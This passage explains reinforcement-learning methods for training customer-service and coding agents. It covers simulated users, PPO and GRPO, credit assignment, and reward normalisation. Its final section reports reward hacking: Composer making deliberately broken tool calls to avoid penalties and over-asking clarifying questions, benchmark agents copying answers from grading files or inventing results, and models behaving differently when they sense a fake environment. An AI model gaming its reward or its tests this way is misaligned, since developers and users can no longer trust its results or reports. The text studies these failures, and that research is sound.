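Training only in the refund shop would also be unwise. When Wang and colleagues trained the smallest agent in just ten environments, its scores fell sharply, probably because it overfitted to those environments. Training in 100 environments produced large gains, and training in 526 produced larger ones.

### Cost and coverage

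Code is much cheaper to run than a language-model simulator, which makes a model call for every result it returns. Each training step used 1,024 attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed 8.5 steps per task on average. If the attempts were that long, the environments would return about 8,700 results per training step and over 800,000 in the full run of 96 training steps. With programmed environments, the main fee was about $1.80 per training step for using GPT-5 as a judge.

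Errors in programmed environments are also easier to find and fix than a simulator's. About 4% of attempts hit an environment error, but a bug produces the same fault every time, so a developer can fix it permanently. A simulator's mistakes vary between attempts and usually look plausible.

Simulators can cover more situations than programmed environments. Code suits applications that keep records, and Wang and colleagues left out web search and browsing. A simulator can attempt anything that text can describe, including actions the programmer didn't anticipate. The two also combine well, and most customer-service training needs both because a customer can't be written as a database.

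### How a simulated user works

To simulate a customer, the developers give a language model a hidden goal and a persona. For the kettle, the prompt might describe an impatient customer who wants $40 back on her card for a parcel that came twelve days ago, and instruct the model not to give her order number until the agent asks. The simulated customer writes the opening message. The software then sends the agent's tool calls to the shop's code and the agent's messages to the customer, who sees the conversation but not the database. The conversation ends when the customer says she has finished, when the agent hands over to a human, or at a turn limit.

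Benchmarks compute the reward in different ways. *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three benchmarks. In ColBench, the agent writes a program from an incomplete description, and the simulated user can see a hidden reference solution. Hidden tests score the program. UserGym is a set of eight environments, including travel planning and persuasion, in which the user reveals what it wants only when asked. In τ²-bench, the simulated user has its own tools, so the agent may have to guide it through steps that the agent can't carry out. As in τ-bench, success depends on the final state and on what the agent has told the user.

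None of these rewards depends solely on whether the simulated user seemed pleased, which is sensible because Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked an agent for cancellations it hadn't completed.

### Learning from a simulated non-expert

Sometimes the user's reaction is the only reward available. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to interview people who want a website but can't specify one. Language models wrote a detailed requirements document from a real website, and this document was the hidden goal. The simulated user knew the document but played a non-expert, who might begin by asking for a recipe-sharing platform.

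The agent divided the job into a tree of topics and asked multiple-choice or ranking questions about each. The user could answer or say it didn't care or didn't know, and its replies changed the rest of the tree. Another model wrote a requirements document from the answers, and a judge model calculated what share of the hidden requirements the document met. Even without training, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.554 with this procedure, compared with 0.359 in free conversation.

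For training, Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the interviewer and a reward that the user alone could supply:

R = − (number of "don't care" replies) / (number of replies)

A second version added rewards from an evaluator that knew the hidden document. It judged whether each topic had brought the agent closer to the user's wishes, and it scored the final result. Training covered only two of the document's five sections, the overview and the core functions. Averaging the reported section scores gives:

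| Training | Trained sections | Other sections | Trained sections, GPT-5 as writer | Other sections, GPT-5 as writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.580 | 0.500 | 0.632 | 0.606 |
| User's reward added | 0.609 | 0.487 | 0.653 | 0.614 |
| User's and evaluator's rewards added | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.687 | 0.640 |

The user's reward alone improved the trained sections by two to three points. Zhou and colleagues say that it also generalises to the untrained sections, but scores there fell by one point in one set-up and rose by one in the other. Only the version with the evaluator clearly improved all of them, and an evaluator who knows what the customer secretly wants exists only in a simulation. The user's reward is also an imprecise measure, since an agent can avoid "don't care" replies by asking about things that matter to everyone.

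### Where simulated users go wrong

In a programmed shop, the same tool call always has the same effect, but a simulated customer can react differently each time to the same message. As a result, according to Cai and colleagues, simulated users drift from their persona, change what they want between otherwise similar conversations, invent answers that the task doesn't support, and reveal information that the agent was supposed to ask for. The agent may then earn or lose a reward for reasons unrelated to its own behaviour.

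Zhou and colleagues found that neither Claude nor GPT-5 would act as a non-expert who says they don't care or don't know, so they used DeepSeek-R1 instead. A more capable model may make a worse simulated user because it tends to be helpful and well informed.

Cai and colleagues address these faults by changing the simulation while training is under way. In their method, EAU, a coding agent (by default Claude Code with Claude Opus 5) reads the logs and conversations and can then edit the simulated user, the environment, the rewards and the training settings. They also wrote a second simulated user out of fixed rules, which decide exactly what it reveals and when. In the recorded ColBench runs, each of the two users handled half of the conversations. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

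| Training | UserGym, average reward | ColBench, success | τ²-bench, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.522 | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| InfoPO, an earlier method | 0.559 | 43.9% | 18.0% |
| EAU | 0.623 | 60.0% | 21.5% |

The gain on ColBench is large, but its cause is hard to identify. Mixing the two simulated users without other changes raised success only from 20.0% to 21.3%, which is within the noise. A coding agent given a general instruction to improve the training, but not the rule-based user or EAU's procedures, reached 20.7%. EAU also had up to five training runs, and Cai and colleagues didn't give the other methods the same amount of compute. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, which most resemble the refund shop, EAU scored 18.1%, below InfoPO's 24.4%.

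The log of failures may be more useful than the scores. ColBench training required the agent to ask a minimum number of questions, but the counter ignored turns in which the agent both asked a question and gave an answer. As a result, 41% of the conversations deadlocked until the coding agent fixed the counter. When the coding agent let the simulated user reveal three facts per reply instead of one, the user gave away the reference solution. A filter meant to limit leaks covered the wrong type of fact, and a cap on disclosures didn't count repeated ones.

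Another change made the simulated user volunteer information more often. One measure of success rose, but the agent asked questions at a rate of 26% instead of 40%, so it was learning to wait for the user to offer information. The coding agent reversed the change despite the higher success rate.

### Comparisons with real people

Zhou and colleagues tested their simulated user against human annotators on 272 unfinished conversations. Each annotator read the hidden requirements and answered the agent's next question. Two annotators gave the same answer 72.2% of the time. On the questions where they agreed, DeepSeek-R1 matched their answer 67.7% of the time, and a smaller model fine-tuned for the role matched it 70.7% of the time. The annotators were playing a part themselves, and the test covered one reply at a time, so it can't show whether a whole conversation would develop as it does with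 a real customer.

Cai and colleagues chose their default simulated user, an 8-billion-parameter model called CoSER, because it had done well in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They also tested the trained agents with GPT-4o-mini as the user. This second test shows the agents hadn't merely adapted to one simulator, but it didn't involve real people.

A simulated user can instead be trained on records of real behaviour. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 355,000 histories from a short-video platform to predict whether a person would like, share, dislike or comment on the next video. A recommendation model then proposes several items for the same person, and the simulator's predicted ratings serve as rewards. Ordinary logs don't allow this comparison, because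 they record a person's reaction only to the item they saw. The researchers report that a recommender with 1.7 billion weights, trained this way, matched or beat much larger models at picking the item a user preferred.

The refund shop could train a simulated customer on its own transcripts in the same way. It would probably sound more like the shop's customers than a prompted model does. But the transcripts record how people reacted to the old agent, so the simulation is least trustworthy where the new agent behaves differently. Cursor prefers real users for much the same reason.

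Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2 at Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that programmed environments must resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, because the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake. It then tries tricks to get a better reward, he says, and so behaves differently in training and in production. This is close to evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is probably being tested. Cassano gives no figures, but he has little reason to invent a fault in his own company's product.

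The generated environments in *Agent World Model* would be easy to recognise as artificial because they have about seven records per table, where a real shop has thousands. Filling the practice shop with anonymised real orders would remove that clue but leave others, such as a customer who replies instantly and never mistypes her order number.

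## Updating the weights on long tasks

Whether a reward comes from a rater, a customer or a database check, training has to turn it into a change in the weights. Cursor's rule for Tab, which multiplies the gradient of an action's log-probability by its reward, is a simple case of the *policy gradient*. For an attempt with many actions, the usual form is

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) · Aₜ ]

where hₜ is everything that came before action aₜ, and Aₜ is the action's *advantage*. The advantage is how much better the attempt will probably go after that action than it usually goes from the same point. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative one less probable.

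Suppose the refund agent handles the cracked kettle correctly 90% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With raw rewards, training would reinforce everything the agent did in the successes, and the failures would have no direct effect. Subtracting the expected reward of 0.9 leaves 0.1 for a success and −0.9 for a failure, so each rare failure has the larger effect. The subtraction also makes the update less noisy. It doesn't change the update on average, because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, so a push that applies equally to all of them cancels out.

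### PPO and its value function

PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. It compares an action's probability now with its probability when the agent took it:

ρ = π(a | h) / π_old(a | h)

Here π_old is the version that produced the batch, not the reference policy. Training then maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

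where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, set ε to 0.2. If a good action had a probability of 10%, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 12%, and for a bad action it stops rewarding decreases below 8%. The minimum matters when an update goes the wrong way. If the good action has fallen to 5%, the clip doesn't apply, and training can push it back up.

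To estimate the advantage, PPO trains a *value function* V, or critic, which predicts the final reward from the history so far. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, start the critic from a pretrained language model, add an output for a single number, and minimise ½(V(h) − R)², where R is the reward that followed. The advantage comes from changes in the prediction:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

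Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is any reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 1 and the critic's prediction rises from 0.6 to 0.8 when the refund agent reads the rules, then falls to 0.1 when it pays the wrong card. The two changes are +0.2 and −0.7. If λ is 0, those are the advantages. If λ is 1, each action's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction just before it, which relies less on the critic but includes the luck of every later step. An accurate critic can therefore locate the mistake, while a poor one blames the wrong action.

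### GRPO

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, needs no critic. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43 = −0.58. The clipped objective then uses these advantages as PPO does.

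If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing from the group. For a task that the agent completes 5% of the time, the chance of this is 0.95⁸ + 0.05⁸, or 66%. At a success rate of 50%, it is under 1%. Developers therefore look for tasks of medium difficulty. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model came to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and created harder ones throughout the run.

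Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more influence. If seven of eight attempts succeed, the one failure gets an advantage of −2.65, even though it may have been a fluke. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested a method built on GRPO and found that leaving out the division tended to help on harder tasks and made little difference on others.

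Wang and Ammanabrolu compared the algorithms on quests in TextWorld, the text adventure game. The table also includes RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Shortest solution and model size | Untrained | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, 1.5 billion weights | 15% | 88% | 51% | 18% |
| 8 steps, 1.5 billion | 1% | 59% | 0% | 2% |
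| 4 steps, 7 billion | 65% | 98% | 97% | 79% |
| 8 steps, 7 billion | 28% | 72% | 47% | 36% |

They conclude that PPO and GRPO significantly outperform RLOO, but RLOO beat GRPO in three of these four comparisons. PPO's lead may not generalize either. On ALFWorld's household tasks with a 1.5-billion-weight model, Feng and colleagues report 54.4% for PPO and 72.8% for GRPO. *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.5% for PPO and 75.5% for GRPO on the same benchmark and model. The 31-point gap between the two PPO results suggests that settings and implementation matter at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

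### One reward for fifty actions

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose the refund agent takes fifty actions, and the only bad one is a payment to the wrong card. In the group above, all fifty get −0.58. The credit assignment problem is severe in attempts this long, and long attempts are common. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns and cites a programming set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

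The undeserved blame averages out only over many attempts, as it does with preferences between whole trajectories. If checking the card raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, the agent needs about 150 attempts with the check and 150 without it before the difference in success rates is twice its standard error.

A more direct method is to return to the exact situation, try each action, and finish each attempt under the same policy and scoring. Zhang shows that the average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of how much the choice matters. Returning to the same situation is possible in a programmed environment because the software can restore the database to its earlier state.

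Logs alone may not even show whether an action helps or hurts. Suppose every attempt succeeds, and the shop's software makes the agent ask for a photograph whenever a parcel is flagged for fraud, but the logs omit the flag. Flagged cases might have failed without the photograph, or unflagged customers might have given up if asked for one. Both possibilities fit the logs, but the first is a reason to train the agent to ask more often, and the second is a reason to train it to ask less often. Zhang's proof has the same structure.

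Testing several actions at every turn usually takes too much computation, though. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, calculate that a full tree with G actions at each of K turns needs Gᴷ⁻¹ trajectories. With eight actions and ten turns, that is 134 million.

### Credit for each turn

Li and colleagues keep PPO's critic but have it make one prediction per turn instead of one per token. Within a message, each new token barely changes the history, but a whole page of tool output may arrive between messages. They argue that a critic trained on both kinds of change learns a blurred average. Their version, turn-PPO, treats each complete response as one action and needs no more compute than standard PPO. They report that it gets better results than standard PPO on WebShop and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

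Developers can also add rewards for intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer trivia questions in two turns, a search followed by an answer. The agent could earn a reward for a correct answer and smaller ones for a working search call and for finding text that contained the answer. When trained with only the reward for a correct answer, it ended up making no working searches and answering no questions correctly. With all the rewards added into one total for the attempt, it answered 33% of questions correctly, and with each reward credited to its own turn, it answered 50%.

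The benefit was much smaller with PPO. In tests on seven sets of questions, with up to four turns and a judge model scoring each turn, accuracy averaged 44.7% with turn-level rewards and 43.2% with the final reward alone. PPO's critic already spreads credit across the attempt, so turn-level rewards may add less. When Wei and colleagues split the attempts and trained on each turn separately, accuracy fell to between 28% and 34%. These agents often earned high rewards for their searches but still got the answer wrong. A refund agent rewarded for each order lookup could go wrong in the same way.

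More frequent rewards don't reliably help. In another of Wang and Ammanabrolu's TextWorld tests, PPO reached 41% with a reward only at the end, 29% with one about every three steps, and 58% with one at nearly every step. The untrained agent did at least as well as the 29% agent. On programming tasks, where they used GRPO, a reward for passing the whole test suite left the agent at 4.2%, about where it started, while a reward for the share of tests passed raised it to 22%. Rewards based on tests written by GPT-4.1 gave only 9.3%. The programming experiment had 25 test tasks and reported results as the share of tests passed, which may favour the agent trained on that measure.

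### Comparing actions from similar situations

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, finds comparisons in attempts that the agent has already made:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task from the same starting point.
2. Software finds situations that occur more than once, such as the same page of search results, and groups the actions taken there.
3. Each action gets the reward that eventually followed it, discounted for every step in between.
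4. The action's step-level advantage is that discounted reward minus the group's average, sometimes divided by the standard deviation.
5. Training adds this to the attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage.

In one WebShop example, an agent on a results page opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another attempt, it clicks through to the next page and never finds the item. If buying takes one more step and the discount factor is 0.95, opening the right item gets 0.95, opening the wrong one gets 0.95³ = 0.86, and going to the next page gets 0. Subtracting the average gives +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. Opening the wrong item still gets some credit because the agent recovered, but less than opening the right one.

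GiGPO's extra calculations take about half a second in a training step of about six minutes. But the method needs situations to repeat. More than 65% did in ALFWorld, whereas customers seldom write identical messages. Without repeats, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Agents looking at the same page may also have different histories. One that has already issued a refund for an order should act differently from one that hasn't.

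*Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. It compares situations by the words they share, with rarer words counting more, and weights the other attempts' rewards by exp(similarity/0.1), so a situation with a similarity of 1 counts about seven times as much as one with 0.8. This suits varied text better than exact matching does, but relying on word overlap is risky in the refund shop, where two nearly identical records may differ only in the card number.

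The method also gives more weight to successes on hard tasks and less to failures on easy ones. But with the reported settings, this changes an advantage by at most 2.3%, so the similarity weighting probably accounts for most of the improvement.

GiGPO combines the whole-attempt and step-level advantages in a fixed ratio. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets this ratio for each action based on how improbable the agent's response was, and reports the highest average success among the methods it compares.

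### Judging the plan separately

An attempt can fail because the plan was bad or because the agent carried out a good plan badly. StraTA, a method from Xue and colleagues, separates these two causes. The agent writes a short strategy before it acts and keeps it in its prompt throughout. For each task, the agent generates four strategies and makes eight attempts under each. Training compares strategies by the average reward of their best four attempts, so that poor execution counts less against a good plan. It compares actions only with those in attempts under the same strategy. The agent also reviews each attempt and flags steps that neither followed the plan nor made progress, and each flagged step receives a penalty of 0.1.

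The table gives success rates for a 1.5-billion-weight model, with each paper's own GRPO result for comparison.

| Method | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, new method | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 72.8% | 86.1% | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| Proximity-based | 70.3% | 90.6% | 52.2% | 67.1% |
| StraTA | 75.5% | 90.7% | 62.2% | 82.5% |

All three methods do much better than GRPO. StraTA's lead on WebShop is harder to interpret because it used 32 attempts per task and GiGPO used eight, though StraTA's GRPO comparison also used 32. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed strategy may become a hindrance when the situation changes. For example, a customer asking for a refund might mention a second broken item halfway through the conversation.

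### A written hint at the faulty step

Cursor used a different remedy for Composer 2.5. In one example, the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error, and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint listing the available tools just before the faulty message. It then uses on-policy distillation, as JD.com's researchers did with customers' corrections, to train the model to assign the same probabilities without the hint as it does with it. The distillation applies only to that turn, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole attempt.

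The agent learns where it went wrong and what would have been better, but someone or something has to find the mistake and write a correct hint. Cursor says it used the method for coding style and communication as well as tool calls, but gives no measurement of its effect.

### Why training becomes unstable

Performance can improve for hours during training on long tasks and then collapse. Li and colleagues saw this with GRPO on WebShop and Sokoban, especially when the model wrote long reasoning.

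One cause is stale data, since an attempt with fifty turns may finish after the weights have changed. The ratio ρ corrects for this, but over a whole response the ratios of its tokens multiply. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more probable, the response has become 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, times as probable. If the response's advantage is positive, the clip removes it from the update. If the advantage is negative, the minimum in PPO's objective selects the unclipped value, and a single stale response can produce a very large update. As a remedy, Li and colleagues mention using the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.01 here.

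Data can be slightly off-policy even when the weights haven't changed. Developers often generate attempts with one program, designed for speed, and compute updates with another. The two programs round differently and calculate in a different order, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities, and these differences accumulate over a long attempt. Developers can make the programs calculate in the same way, or store the first program's probabilities and correct for the difference. Wang and Ammanabrolu test many other settings but don't measure the effect of this mismatch or of stale data.

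Training can also remove the variety it depends on. As successful actions become more probable, the eight attempts in a group become more alike, until they all succeed or fail together and GRPO has nothing to compare. Late in Feng and colleagues' training, most repeated situations appeared six to eight times across the eight attempts, a sign that the agent was doing nearly the same thing each time. That is fine if the agent has found the best approach, but a problem if it hasn't, because it stops trying others. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, doesn't always help. Xue and colleagues still got very similar strategies when they raised it, so they generated 32 for each task and kept the four that differed most.

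Wang and Ammanabrolu tested several PPO settings on the four-step quests, after 30 passes through the training tasks. Success was 43% with a KL penalty of 0.001, 66% with 0.005 and 78% with 0.01. The stronger penalty may mainly speed up early learning, because agents with the weakest penalty reached at least 80% in the main experiments, which ran five times as long. Doubling the learning rates, which set the size of each update, raised the 78% to 90%. Lowering the discount factor from 1 to 0.99 cut it to 66%. Their PPO discounts at every token, so with a factor of 0.99, a reward counts for only 13% of its value 200 tokens earlier.

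### Combining human judgements with simulated practice

A company that has both human feedback and simulated experience must decide which to use first, how much of each to use, and how to put their rewards on a common scale.

Wang and Ammanabrolu tested the order and proportion of demonstrations and reinforcement learning. They gave each run a budget of 1,000 units and assumed that a demonstration uses ten units and a practice attempt uses one. The demonstrations came first, and they were TextWorld's own solutions, used in place of human ones.

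| Demonstrations | Practice attempts | Success on the same kind of quest | Success on harder quests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 54% | 11% |
| 20 | 800 | 62% | 15% |
| 40 | 600 | 72% | 44% |
| 60 | 400 | 85% | 59% |
| 80 | 200 | 95% | 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 95% | 55% |

The recommended mix is 60 demonstrations and 400 attempts. The evidence strongly supports using some demonstrations but only weakly supports that exact mix. Compared with demonstrations alone, the mix scores four points higher on harder quests and ten points lower on familiar ones, and with 100 test quests a four-point difference could easily be chance. Demonstrations from the wrong domain did harm, as performance collapsed when agents that had first imitated ALFWorld solutions practised in TextWorld.

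DreamGym's agents did best with simulation first and real practice afterwards, and the shopping agent did slightly better when trained on purchases before corrections. By analogy, the refund shop could start with its staff's demonstrations, continue in the practice shop, and finish with ratings of real conversations. The agent would then learn to use the tools through plentiful practice, and the scarce human ratings would go to an agent close to its final form. Neither experiment combined human ratings with a practice environment, so this order is a reasonable guess.

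The ratio of human-rated to simulated attempts matters most when both are in the same batch. If a batch has 1,000 simulated attempts and ten rated ones, the ratings have about 1% of the influence. Giving each rated attempt a weight of 100 makes the two sources equally influential, but one careless rating then counts as much as 100 simulated attempts. Developers can also leave the ratings out of the reward and add a separate DPO loss on rated pairs, though they still have to choose its weight.

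Adding rewards together creates a less obvious problem. Suppose a database check gives 1 or 0, while a reward model trained on human ratings gives scores between 2 and 10. Four attempts at the forty-five-day-old parcel might turn out like this:

| Attempt | Check | Reward model | Advantage from raw sum | Normalised, then added | Normalised, check counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses coldly | 1 | 2 | −1.10 | −0.18 | +0.82 |
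| Refuses kindly | 1 | 6 | +0.37 | +1.17 | +2.17 |
| Pays warmly | 0 | 10 | +1.46 | +0.52 | −0.48 |
| Pays curtly | 0 | 4 | −0.73 | −1.51 | −2.51 |

With the raw sum, training most encourages the warm message that breaks the thirty-day rule. The check and the reward model have equal weights, but their scores have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2.96, so the reward model has about six times the influence. GRPO subtracts the average scores, so they don't matter.

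Normalising means subtracting each signal's average and dividing by its standard deviation before adding the signals together. The kind refusal then scores highest, but the warm payment still has a positive advantage, because the signals have equal influence and enough warmth can make up for a broken rule. Both payments become less probable only when the check counts twice. Normalising removes differences in scale, but developers still have to decide how heavily to penalise a broken rule.

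Wei and colleagues normalised the rewards for searching and answering separately, and their method beat the one that merged the rewards by 17 points. But their method also credited each reward to the turn that earned it, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the separate normalisation contributed. None of the rewards came from people.

Normalising within a small group can also magnify noise. If the reward model scores eight attempts between 5.00 and 5.02, dividing by the standard deviation makes those trivial differences as influential as real differences in quality. Using a standard deviation calculated over many tasks avoids this. Xue and colleagues instead clip the total reward to between −1 and 1, which stops any one term from growing without limit but discards information. For example, a badly formatted action in a failed attempt already gets −1, so making it far too long adds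 no further penalty.

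## Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining reward through a flaw in how developers assign it, without doing what they meant to encourage. If the people who rate a shop's refund agent never check delivery dates, for example, an agent that refunds every parcel will collect high ratings while the shop loses money. The agent doesn't have to intend to cheat, because training reinforces any rewarded action, including one that exploits the flaw by accident.

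The flaw an agent exploits can be in the reward model, which may give high scores to some bad answers. It can be in the checker or the practice environment, for example if the agent can open the file that holds the expected results or a simulated user gives away the answer. It can also be in the pipeline, the software that turns records of use into rewards. The repair depends on where the flaw is. For example, more human comparisons may improve a reward model, but they won't stop an agent from opening the answer file.

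### Over-optimising a reward model

When training optimises a language model too far against a reward model, the measured reward keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

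With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, true quality followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

If a is 1 and b is 0.25, best-of-n quality peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, quality returns to its starting level. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance.

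Random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better than average. Expected quality rises only half as much as the score, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must behave differently or that something else is also going wrong. A likely cause is error that grows as training produces answers unlike those the reward model learned to judge.

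*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a related point with a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. Every score is wrong, but the model still ranks answers perfectly, so it causes no decline. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy matters most among the best answers. For the shop, a reward model that ranks two bad refusals in the wrong order does little harm, but one that ranks a warm but forbidden payment above a kind refusal will train the agent to pay.

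Researchers have since found over-optimisation in other set-ups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. In a medical test, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the measured score rose to 72%.

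Quality sometimes falls without rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained with GRPO whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while its measured reward went up. By the end of training, 141 of 320 held-out answers had changed from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. The answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

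Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of data lets developers go. A reward model with 70 billion weights supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights on them. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. If K is much smaller than log M, they leave improvement unused. If it is much larger, they risk exploiting the reward model's errors. Doubling the comparisons justifies increasing K by only log 2, or about 0.7.

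The returns on data therefore diminish quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. The formula fitted the peak quality closely, though plain log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels and the smallest reward model. Aouad and colleagues used no human raters, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy. An agent in training can reach behaviour that its original version would almost never produce, so its safe limit may be lower.

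### Composer's two hacks

Jackson and colleagues describe two hacks that Composer learned from live use, both through flaws in the pipeline. The first arose because Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. Trying is worth

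0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

and a discarded attempt is worth 0, so the broken call is the better choice. In general, trying is worth 2p − 1 for a chance of success p, which means that breaking the call pays whenever p is below 50%.

Training could teach Composer to make broken tool calls even though Cursor discarded the examples that contained them. A discarded example changes no weights, but each failed attempt lowers the probability of the valid calls that led to it. Since probabilities add up to one, the alternatives become more likely, including broken calls. This happens whenever the valid attempts at a hard task have a negative average reward after any baseline is subtracted.

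Cursor fixed the flaw by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, attempting the task is better, even at an expected reward of −0.6. The same holds for any task with some chance of success.

In the second hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This was harder to spot because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave it no incentive to return to editing. Jackson and colleagues write that the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply without intervention. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share, but did not publish the new formula.

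A possible fix is to penalize questions. If edits earn +1 or −1 and a question earns 0, asking is better whenever an edit has less than a 50% chance of success. If a question earns −0.2, the threshold falls to 40%. Too large a penalty would bring back the overeager editing that Cursor also wanted to avoid.

### Whether users expose hacks

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every stage of the pipeline can contain a flaw. But they argue that hacks are harder to sustain in live training. A model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so they object when a model cheats, and each attempted hack helps identify a flaw in the pipeline.

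This is plausible for broken tool calls, which give the programmer no result. It is less convincing for the increase in clarifying questions, which Cursor caught by monitoring the editing rate. A user may find one extra question reasonable and not know that other users are also getting more of them.

The argument fails when users like the hacked behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites findings that users prefer long answers to concise ones and that reward models learn this bias. An agent that pads its answers would then get better feedback from real people. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that flattery works the same way. A customer who receives a forbidden refund also has no reason to report it.

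Jackson and colleagues say that training a model to earn more reward improves it if the reward captures what users want. But much of the problem is finding a reward that does. Even with such a reward, the refund agent also has duties to the shop and to other customers, who take no part in the conversation.

### Loopholes in the environment

A programmed environment usually has no user to complain about bad results, so a loophole can stay open until a developer finds it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested how often thirteen models used such loopholes when an honest solution was available. The agents had a command line, a Python interpreter and a folder of files. Each task involved processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs or reconstructing records. As in many public tests of agents, the folder also contained grading scripts and other material that the agents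 weren't meant to use.

A separate grader recomputed the right answers, while fixed rules searched the log of each attempt for exploits. The exploits included copying answers from files outside the task, altering the measurement and inventing results for steps the agent had skipped. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged attempts by hand. Of the flagged attempts, 47 were correctly flagged, and none of the unflagged attempts contained exploits.

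The exploit rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 11.8% for OpenAI's o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial text training as R1-Zero, exploited loopholes in only 0.6% of attempts. After that initial training, V3 went through mainly supervised fine-tuning, whereas R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning.

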